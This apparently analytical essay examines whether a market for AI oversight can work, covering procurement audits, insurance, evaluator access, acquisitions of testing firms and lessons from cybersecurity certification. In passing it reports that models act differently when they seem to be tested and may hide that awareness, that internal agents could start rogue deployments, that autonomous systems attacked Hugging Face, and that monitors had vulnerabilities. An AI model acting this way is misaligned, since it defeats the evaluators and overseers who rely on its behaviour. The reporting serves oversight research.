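When a government contract requires an audit, the most a developer will pay for it depends on the profit it expects from the contract. A developer that expects a 20% profit on a $300 million contract would pay up to $60 million for the audit that lets it bid, however small the risk. On a $2 million contract, it would expect a profit of $400,000, so it would not buy a $900,000 audit and would bid only if it already had one that the agency accepted. Procurement rules therefore work best for large contracts, or where many agencies accept the same audit. If ten agencies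 accept the same audit, the developer can spread the cost over more sales, but the vendor sells one audit instead of ten.

An agency naturally focuses on the product it is buying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including the AI systems it uses internally and never sells. METR found that AI agents used inside four developers could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, and a procurement rule that covers only the purchased product would miss such internal systems.

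Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. An agency that asks for a certificate only at the time of bidding could rely on an outdated one for years. Requiring new tests after every major change would protect the agency better and give the vendor a steadier income.

### How an insurer could create customers

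Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a yearly bill, which a finance department is less likely to overlook. But it can reduce demand for oversight. If a company's general liability policy covers harm from its AI agents, and the insurer ignores those agents when setting the premium, the insurer bears the loss and the company has little reason to pay for monitoring.

One remedy is an exclusion, a clause that removes certain losses from a policy. If a policy excludes AI losses, the company bears them again and may look for a separate policy to cover them. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to decide on exclusions for AI, and urge governments to settle the requests quickly "one way or the other". Either decision would help vendors, since companies would at least know which losses they have to bear themselves.

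An insurer can also tie its premium to proof of good practice. Suppose it charges its expected claims plus 25% for costs and profit. The illustrative deployer, with its 4% chance of a $20 million loss, would pay $1 million a year, or $500,000 if monitoring halved that chance. It would then spend up to the $500,000 saved each year on monitoring and any certificate the insurer required as proof, compared with up to $400,000 if it had no insurance.

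The insurer pays when a certified company has an accident, so it has a stake in whether the certificate indicates lower risk. This makes insurers more promising than most customers for meeting the third of the five conditions, telling good products from bad. But they need data from many companies to do this. With 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified companies like the deployer, an insurer would expect about 20 claims a year from the first group and 40 from the second, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 companies in each group, it would expect about two claims and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even a clear difference might only mean that careful companies are more likely to seek certificates.

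The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in connecting insurance with testing. Its AIUC-1 standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, are working together on what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. As Desai describes it, the offering combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an older examination of a service company's general controls. Assessors also test the agents every quarter. This should suit agents, which change often, and it gives testers work four times a year instead of once.

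Companies are buying AIUC-1 certification. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its AI agents certified and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. It has also joined a group of more than 250 security leaders from large companies who help shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, called KPMG's decision a signal to every enterprise about serious AI adoption. He was appealing to customers' trust, so demand for AIUC-1 may so far come more from corporate buyers who question their suppliers than from insurers.

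AIUC itself accredits the firms that assess companies against its standard. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, instead relies on independently accredited certification bodies. AIUC's arrangement lets it change the tests quickly. Lax assessors will cost AIUC money if it bears part of the cost of claims, but it may be tempted to tolerate them, at least until claims arrive, if its income depends mostly on how many companies adopt the standard.

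### Why catastrophic losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the illustrative deployer. If their accidents are unrelated, it can expect about 40 claims a year, totaling $800 million, and will very rarely receive more than 60. Premiums of $1 million per company bring in $1 billion, so a moderate reserve covers the bad years.

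Now suppose all 1,000 companies run their agents on the same AI model, and a fault in it would hit all of them at once. If the chance of a fault is still 4% a year, the expected loss is still $800 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $20 billion in the year the fault appears. Premiums cover only $1 billion of that, so the insurer needs access to another $19 billion at all times. If keeping that money available cost 8% a year, that would come to about $1.5 billion annually, nearly twice the expected claims. Few companies would want a policy at that price.

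An insurer would probably cap what it pays for a shared failure or exclude such failures. Insurance would then create much less demand for preventing them, because an insurer has little reason to make its customers guard against losses it won't have to pay for.

Private insurance can't cover the largest accidents for other reasons too. The developer in the example has no reason to insure against harm beyond the $200 billion it could lose. An insurer would also have little experience from which to price the risk. If six such developers each had a 0.1% chance of disaster a year, the first accident would take 167 years on average, and the technology would be unrecognizable by then. The insurer would have to base premiums on evaluations and expert judgment instead.

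That need could create demand if governments took over part of the risk. A scheme that charged developers according to their risk, like the one discussed in the last section, would require an estimate of each developer's risk, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities could help produce those estimates. Without such a scheme, insurance seems likely to support products like AIUC-1, which protect businesses from ordinary failures of their agents, much more than evaluations of rare catastrophes.

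### Too few qualified assessors

These requirements could produce demand faster than vendors can meet it. Brundage and colleagues list the need to add auditors quickly, without lowering their quality, among the most urgent challenges. The number of people the accord requires depends on what an audit involves. Apollo Research assigned six people to its pilot at OpenAI, and teams of that size at all six signatories would total only 36 people. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role by role. If that took 40 specialists per developer, the six audits would require 240 people.

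A shortage may therefore be hard to see from outside, because all six companies can announce auditors on time if the auditors do narrow work, and the accord does not prevent that.

Accounting firms can add people fastest. In November 2026 Sensiba (2026), one of the 100 largest American accounting firms, announced that it was fully accredited as an AIUC-1 assessor. Accounting firms know how to check evidence and internal controls, but Desai argues that neither they nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations with different skills work together through subcontracts and consortia. They also want assessors to automate procedures where they can, which would let a few specialists cover more systems.

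Frontier developers are the obvious place to recruit specialists in frontier models, but Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would make auditors more independent but keep some of the best-qualified candidates out of the work for a time. Strict qualification rules would exclude superficial auditors but raise prices in the short run, and Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford assessments. Brundage and colleagues favor tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialties, so that an assessor could do simpler work without being qualified for everything.

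Even with more staff, auditors could not yet reliably comply with a law that required them to certify how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In August 2026, Transluce found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this visibly and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

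Brundage and colleagues would start with requirements that assessors can already meet. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord gave vendors less than four weeks to prepare. If governments instead announced the date of each step in advance, vendors could borrow money and hire staff to meet the later ones.

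## Why AI developers may build their own oversight or buy the vendor

Unless a law or a promise requires an outside assessor, a developer that has to show it is managing risk can give the work to its own staff, who know its models better than any vendor does. It can also buy a vendor. Vendors that sell to frontier developers therefore compete with their own customers, which makes it hard to meet the second of the five conditions, that customers buy rather than build.

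### When buying makes sense

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people instead of buying each service on the market because buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. A company does the work itself when those costs are higher than the cost of managing the work internally.

Oliver Williamson later worked out when buying is most expensive. One case is when the work needs assets specific to a single customer, such as software fitted to one company's systems. A supplier that has paid for such software can't sell it elsewhere, so the customer can press for a lower price. The customer is also vulnerable, because it can't quickly replace the supplier. Constant change adds to the problem, since a manager can give an employee a new task but has to renegotiate with a supplier. Buying is also less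 attractive if the supplier must see things that the company hides from its competitors.

The main advantage of buying is that a vendor can spread its costs over several customers. Suppose a set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $12 million to build and $1 million to run on one developer's models. A developer working alone pays $13 million. A vendor serving six developers can cover its costs by charging each of them $3 million. Each developer saves $10 million and should buy unless the contract, security precautions and risk of leaks would cost it more than that.

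Now suppose the product is a check on training. Only $2 million of the work is reusable, and fitting the check to each developer's systems costs $11 million. The vendor has to charge about $11.3 million, so the developer's saving shrinks to $1.7 million. A developer even modestly worried about leaks would keep that work in-house.

### Which products developers would rather make

Developers are most likely to keep interpretability tools and training-time checks in-house. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Training-time checks require even more access. Apollo Research wants third parties to examine saved versions of the model from partway through training, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. These differ between developers and can change from one training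 run to the next.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI is a compromise between building oversight and buying it from a vendor. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which would have brought the work fully in-house.

Evaluations of finished models are easier to buy, because a vendor can run much the same tests on many models without seeing how anyone built them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have their own secrets, such as test questions that they hold back. If a developer knew the questions, it could train its model on them, even by accident. The developer's own staff can try to keep their tests away from the training team, but an outsider can do so more convincingly.

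Whether to build or buy monitoring depends largely on the customer. A developer watching agents on its own internal systems has good reason to build a monitor that fits those systems. A bank that uses agents from three developers might prefer one outside monitor to a separate one from each developer.

A developer can't produce an independent audit in-house. Its own team might do equally careful work, but Brundage and colleagues say outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. In the procurement example in the last section, an audit was worth up to $60 million because an agency required it, and an internal report, however cheap, would have been worth nothing to that agency. So when a developer considers an audit, it weighs the value of being believed against the drawbacks of letting outsiders in. The need for an outsider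 protects audit vendors from in-house competition, as long as developers give them enough access to reach a conclusion.

### What outside evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Risk to the developer |
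|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Low, because the internals stay hidden |
| Gray-box | Also see some internals, such as activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) or the probabilities it gives to possible next words | An outsider could work out details such as the model's size |
| White-box | See all the internals and fine-tune the model, which means training it further | Without safeguards, tampering or theft of the model |

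Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and limited information that they can't always verify. They also tend to have days rather than weeks to do their tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the upper end of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators have more than 20 business days, which is enough time to design new tests, correct them and run them again.

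With so little access, evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. They may also misread good behavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. An evaluator can take that into account if the developer shares the reasoning. But Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness, so it asks for white-box access.

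The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify a level. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information could meet the lowest of the code's standards and might be suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about which case applies.

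Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. It takes up the time of staff who understand the systems, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with these problems. They suggest temporary accounts, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and a single employee who coordinates the work.

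Until then, poor access gives developers more reason to do the work in-house. An evaluator with black-box access and five days will usually learn less than the developer's own team, so the developer gets little from the contract except an outside name on the report. Vendors also have little reason to invest in white-box methods that customers might never let them use.

### Free tools and built-in safeguards

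Developers that want to build their own tests can get much of the software for free. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, uses one AI model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for deception and other bad behavior. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a framework for writing evaluations and running them on different models. AISI has one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and few startups could match that team.

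Free tools weaken the vendor's advantage of scale. If they cut the cost of building the capability tests in the illustration from $12 million to $3 million, a developer working alone would pay $4 million, while a vendor serving six developers would charge each of them $1.5 million. Buying would save each developer $2.5 million instead of $10 million.

But the same tools lower vendors' costs. Apollo Research adopted Inspect as its own evaluation framework in November 2024. A vendor can still charge for private tests, expert interpretation of the results and its independence. Charging for the software that runs the tests will be much harder, and a business based on skilled people usually grows more slowly than one based on software.

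Deployers get safeguards bundled with products they already use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer content filters with the AI models on their cloud platforms. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor called auto mode that allows or blocks the agent's next action. OpenAI has a similar feature, auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex.

A bundled monitor can eliminate most of what a deployer would pay for an independent one, even if the bundled monitor is worse. The illustrative deployer faced a 4% chance of a $20 million loss and would pay up to $400,000 a year to halve that chance. Suppose a monitor included with its agents already cuts the chance to 2.4%. An independent monitor that lowers it to 2% is then worth only $80,000 a year. If the independent monitor instead caught half of what the bundled one missed, the chance would fall to 1.2%, and the monitor would be worth $240,000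 a year. Independent vendors therefore do best when their products fail in different ways from the developer's, which may be hard to achieve if they build on the same AI model as the bundled monitor.

### Promptfoo and other acquisitions

OpenAI acquired Promptfoo about two years after Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded it in 2024. The startup sold tools that test AI applications, including by attacking them automatically. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, that 130,000 used it each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The firm had 23 employees. Anyone could use its open-source tools without paying, so the usage figures are better evidence of usefulness than of revenue.

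On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents at work. Automated testing would become "a native part" of the platform and look for problems such as data leaks, tool misuse and ways around a model's restrictions. Companies would also get test records to show that they had met compliance rules. Neither announcement gave a price.

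The founders' explanation fits the theory well. They wrote that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on the models. As outsiders they could test a customer's application, but at OpenAI they could also help change the underlying model, without negotiating what they were allowed to see.

Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tools open source and continue supporting other companies' models. Open code gives users some protection, because they can inspect it and maintain their own version if OpenAI stops maintaining it. But a company owned by OpenAI is not an independent vendor, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its models compare with its rivals' in these tests. A business that builds agents on OpenAI's platform and tests them only with the platform's tools has no outside check on the platform or the tools. It may still be safer than if it ran no tests.

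OpenAI had made a similar deal in December 2025, when it agreed to buy Neptune, whose software helped AI researchers track their training runs. Neptune then said it would close its service to outside customers, a worse outcome for other developers than the one Promptfoo promised. Training-time tools like Neptune's are also the kind that a developer has most reason to own.

Cybersecurity companies have been buying AI testing firms too. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. The products are still independent in the basic sense that no frontier developer owns them, and the deals gave these small vendors access to large sales forces. The remaining startups have to compete with security suites that include AI testing, but investors don't seem discouraged. The eight agent-security companies mentioned earlier raised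 their $372 million after OpenAI announced the Promptfoo purchase.

An evaluator valued for its independence has more to lose from being acquired. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter saying that frontier developers should not own or govern the organizations that assess them from inside, and should have no other significant business with them. If developers accepted the second rule, a vendor could not both sell tools to a developer and assess it. That would limit conflicts of interest but also stop an evaluator from supporting itself by selling software to the same few customers.

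### Why developers still hire outsiders

Even so, developers with large safety teams keep bringing in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes guarding against blind spots and getting outside confirmation of the company's safety claims among its reasons. An internal team can look for blind spots, but it may have the same ones as the colleagues whose work it checks.

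In 2026 Apollo Research ran pilots to test the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their coding agents. It published lessons from the first pilot, on Anthropic's auto mode, in July and tested OpenAI's auto-review in September. Each developer had its monitor checked for weaknesses by people who hadn't designed it. Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitor and is working with the company to reduce them. Apollo also sells its own monitor, so both developers let a possible competitor look for faults in their products, presumably because they thought its expertise was worth it. The pilots are good evidence that developers want this kind of help, but not of how much they would pay for it.

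Apollo has since decided to put most of its effort in this area into embedded evaluations, in which its staff work inside the developer. It thinks these evaluations give a fuller picture of how monitoring works. A monitor that does well in a test can still protect very little if the company ignores its alarms or doesn't apply it to every agent.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late to address risks from internal use. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says final testing could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do more embedded work, but GovAI, a research institute, reached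 a similar conclusion. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that working on site can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls, which could ease one of the main objections to hiring them.

OpenAI's first embedded assessments give outsiders some of what the theory predicts a developer would keep to itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. According to Mowshowitz, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), including saved versions of the model and records from the monitors.

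The assessors still have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

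OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced Apollo's pilot assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Transluce has more reason for optimism because it and OpenAI plan to follow its six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

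Outsiders can also compare developers, which no internal team can do properly because rivals won't give it access. METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of models from both OpenAI and Meta. A vendor that has seen a failure at one company knows to look for it at the next, and can tell a developer whether its problem is unusual. This experience should be worth paying for, but it also makes developers worry about leaks, so a vendor needs strict rules about what information its staff may take from one customer to another.

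Embedding assessors takes a lot of labor, but frontier developers seem able to afford it. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. If six specialists worked at one developer all year and each cost $500,000, they would cost $3 million in total, plus computing. The illustrative developer in an earlier section would pay up to $100 million a year for a product that halved its risk of disaster, so the assessors would have to reduce that risk by only about 1.5% to justify the $3 million. A developer that turns them away is probably more concerned about what they would see or publish than about the price.

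## Cybersecurity, a large market whose buyers struggle to judge quality

Cybersecurity is probably the closest large precedent for selling AI oversight. Big companies employ their own security staff but still buy a great deal from outside vendors. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that worldwide spending on information security will reach $247.5 billion in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027, as Software Strategies Blog reports. Gartner (2025) had put 2025 spending at $213 billion. The industry meets the first two of the five conditions, since customers clearly have reasons to pay and they buy much of what they need from outside. It has far more trouble with the third, because buyers struggle to tell good products from bad.

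### Why companies pay

Attackers are the most obvious reason. In 2024, victims of internet crime reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI, and many of these losses are hard to miss. A ransomware gang, for example, locks a company's files and then contacts the company to demand a ransom.

Theft of data is easier to hide, and until 2003 an American company that lost its customers' records could usually keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect that July required companies to tell the people affected, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Notices led to lawsuits and bad press, which shifted part of the customers' loss onto the company. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a modest effect.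 The notices also gave researchers and insurers a record of breaches they could count.

In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The card companies require it in their contracts with the banks that process payments, and those banks require it in their contracts with merchants. Large merchants need a full assessment every year, often from an industry-approved outside firm, while most small ones can assess themselves with a questionnaire. A merchant that refuses to comply risks fines and, eventually, losing its ability to take cards. The standard created many customers for scans, firewalls and assessments without any new law.

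Customers similarly ask software and cloud companies for a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the seller's controls against criteria for security and, if the seller wishes, other matters such as privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The seller chooses its own controls, so two clean reports can describe quite different levels of protection. Complex Systems' podcast *Delve into compliance theatre* describes such compliance rules as intentionally viral. A company that has to show it controls its suppliers asks them for reports, and they ask their own suppliers. This demand also supports companies that sell software for preparing the reports. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the annual recurring revenue of one of them, Vanta, at about $220 million in 2025.

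Insurance is probably a weaker influence. Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, a small fraction of security spending. Insurers still affect what companies buy because they ask about specific protections before offering a policy, though they can't always trust the answers. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password).

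### Lemons and credence goods

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His example was used cars, but the same could happen with monitors for AI agents. The illustrative deployer in earlier sections would pay up to $400,000 a year for a monitor that halves its risk. Suppose half the vendors sell such a monitor, which costs them $300,000 a year to provide. The other half sell one that is worth $50,000 a year to the deployer and costs $20,000 to provide.

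A deployer that can't tell good monitors from poor ones will pay at most their average value, $225,000. Vendors of good monitors would lose $75,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Only poor monitors remain, and deployers then offer no more than $50,000. No good monitors are sold, even though each sale would have created $100,000 of value after costs.

This collapse isn't inevitable. If 72% of vendors were good, the average value would be $302,000, and the good vendors could just about stay in the market. Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. Guarantees and brands work best when buyers eventually find out what they bought, as the owner of a used car usually does within months.

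The buyer of a credence good may never learn how good it was. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and one of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which a patient feels much the same whether the appendix was healthy or diseased. Some security products are easier to judge. An office quickly learns whether its spam filter works, and it can check a backup by restoring files from it. Software that should detect a skilled intruder is much closer to a credence good, because the buyer may never discover an intruder it misses.

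Sellers may not know how good their products are either, as Ian Grigg argued about security in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008). This seems at least as true of AI monitors, whose makers can't be sure how a more capable model would try to evade them. Akerlof's remedies are then even weaker. A vendor that offers a guarantee without knowing whether its product works is making a bet, and buyers can learn little from its confidence.

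Even a buyer who could judge quality might not care enough to do so. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't bear the losses. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

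Anderson saw a related problem in formal evaluations of security products. The manufacturer paid for the evaluation, so it had a strong incentive to pick the evaluator that would ask the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues propose standardized terms of engagement to stop AI developers from similarly seeking out favorable auditors.

### A trust seal that was a bad sign

Certificates are supposed to let buyers benefit from an expert's judgment. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether privacy seals on websites did this. Many websites at the time displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year, or from its competitor BBBOnLine. Visitors seemed to take the seals as a sign of good conduct in general, not just on privacy.

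Edelman, who sat on the advisory board of the company SiteAdvisor, measured websites' conduct using its test results, which visitors and certifiers didn't have. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered onto virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists.

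Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, untrustworthy sites were more likely to have it (about 0.38% of them did, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites), so a careful visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

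The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which suggests that it did not arise only because certified sites were more complex and had more ways to fail. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things, since a site could flood its users with email without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe had some requirements, but not that they were strict enough. In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks.

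The seal seems to have become less reliable as more sites joined. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, while 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had to assume that sites' conduct hadn't changed by the time of the tests. The reputable early members may have given the seal a good name, and less reputable sites could then buy the seal to benefit from it. That could continue for years if visitors were slow to learn that the seal had become less reliable.

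BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the sample was too small for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. It was also the smaller business. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed its privacy program to new applicants.

### Checklists and penetration tests

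An assessor with a checklist checks whether a company has certain protections, such as requiring multi-factor authentication and reviewing who has access when an employee leaves. The assessor looks at policies, settings and a sample of records. This is fairly cheap, and two competent assessors should reach similar answers. But a company can have every item on the list and still leave attackers a way in that the list doesn't cover.

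In a penetration test, a company hires experts to attack it. The two sides agree in advance which systems the testers may attack and what they must not do. The testers look for weaknesses and try to combine them, for example by using a stolen password to reach an old server and then using that server to reach the customer database. Afterward they report how they got in. The company fixes the flaws and may pay for a retest. PCI DSS requires both kinds of work from merchants with substantial card systems, so the two are often complements.

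The buyer of a penetration test can check a positive finding, for example when the testers produce records from the customer database. A report that lists no serious flaws is still a credence good, because the buyer cannot tell whether the testers missed any.

A company can reduce this uncertainty by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its eight flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total, of which the teams have found 14. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. A cheaper option is to plant a few known flaws and see how many the testers report.

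AI developers could use both methods on evaluators and monitors. The confidentiality problem isn't new. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms. They also worry that AI auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise".

### Do certificates and controls prevent breaches?

Some certified companies have suffered very large breaches. The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. One case can't show that the standard is useless, because even if certification halved the risk of a breach, many certified companies would still be breached.

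Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells PCI assessments, reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. It also found that fewer than a third of companies still met the whole standard within a year of passing. If compliance made no difference, roughly a quarter of the breached companies should have been compliant. This is evidence that the standard helps, but some of the difference probably arises because investigators who know a breach occurred look harder for lapses than an assessor does on a yearly visit.

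Insurance claims give better evidence about particular protections. In a study published in 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that hardened their systems, by switching off unneeded features and tightening default settings, were between five and six times less likely to have an incident than clients that didn't. Multi-factor authentication, which insurers often insist on, reduced the likelihood by a factor of only 1.4, and only for clients that used it for all important access.

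Buying more security equipment can also backfire. The insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. Attackers may have been exploiting flaws in the firewall, or its owners may have tended to have older systems.

The British government says that organizations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic kinds of control aimed at common attacks, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because careful organizations are more likely to get certified, but even a fraction of that reduction would be worth the price.

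This evidence suggests that some controls work much better than others, and that passing an assessment only weakly indicates which ones a company has. Cyber insurers can learn which controls work better from their claims history, but AI insurers don't yet have a comparable record.

### Delve

Delve, a start-up that sold AI-assisted compliance with SOC 2 and other standards, had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026, *Delve*, a post by an anonymous writer called deepdelver, accused the company of faking much of that compliance. The post drew on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked audit reports, and alleged that the company hosted public pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. According to Inc., the writer also claimed that the company fabricated evidence and sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Sacra reports that the allegations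 covered 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports.

Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" (The Tech, 2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. But Delve conceded that it had grown too fast and fallen short, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. It dropped some auditors and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company.

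The allegations remain contested, and honest reports also look alike because they use templates. If the allegations are true, buyers failed to notice because a single SOC 2 report doesn't look odd to the customer who receives it. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of reports, which a leak made possible. Chio, who runs the vendor Coverbase, argues that corporate buyers demand a SOC 2 report and then tend to look no deeper. Some may not want to, since the report lets them complete a purchase.

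Inc. reports that after the story became public, several Delve clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors. Sacra expects Vanta and other established firms to benefit. The damage to Delve's reputation did affect its business, but that depended on an anonymous accuser. If a public body held every AI audit report, even confidentially, it could run the same comparison without waiting for a leak.

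### Counting flaws found and flaws fixed

Even a vendor that publishes detailed results can be hard to judge. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use its models to look for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Much of the work concerns open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals and a ledger of individual findings. These were the figures on 2 November:

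| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the fix rate at about 0.6%, with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. It also calculated that since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 findings.

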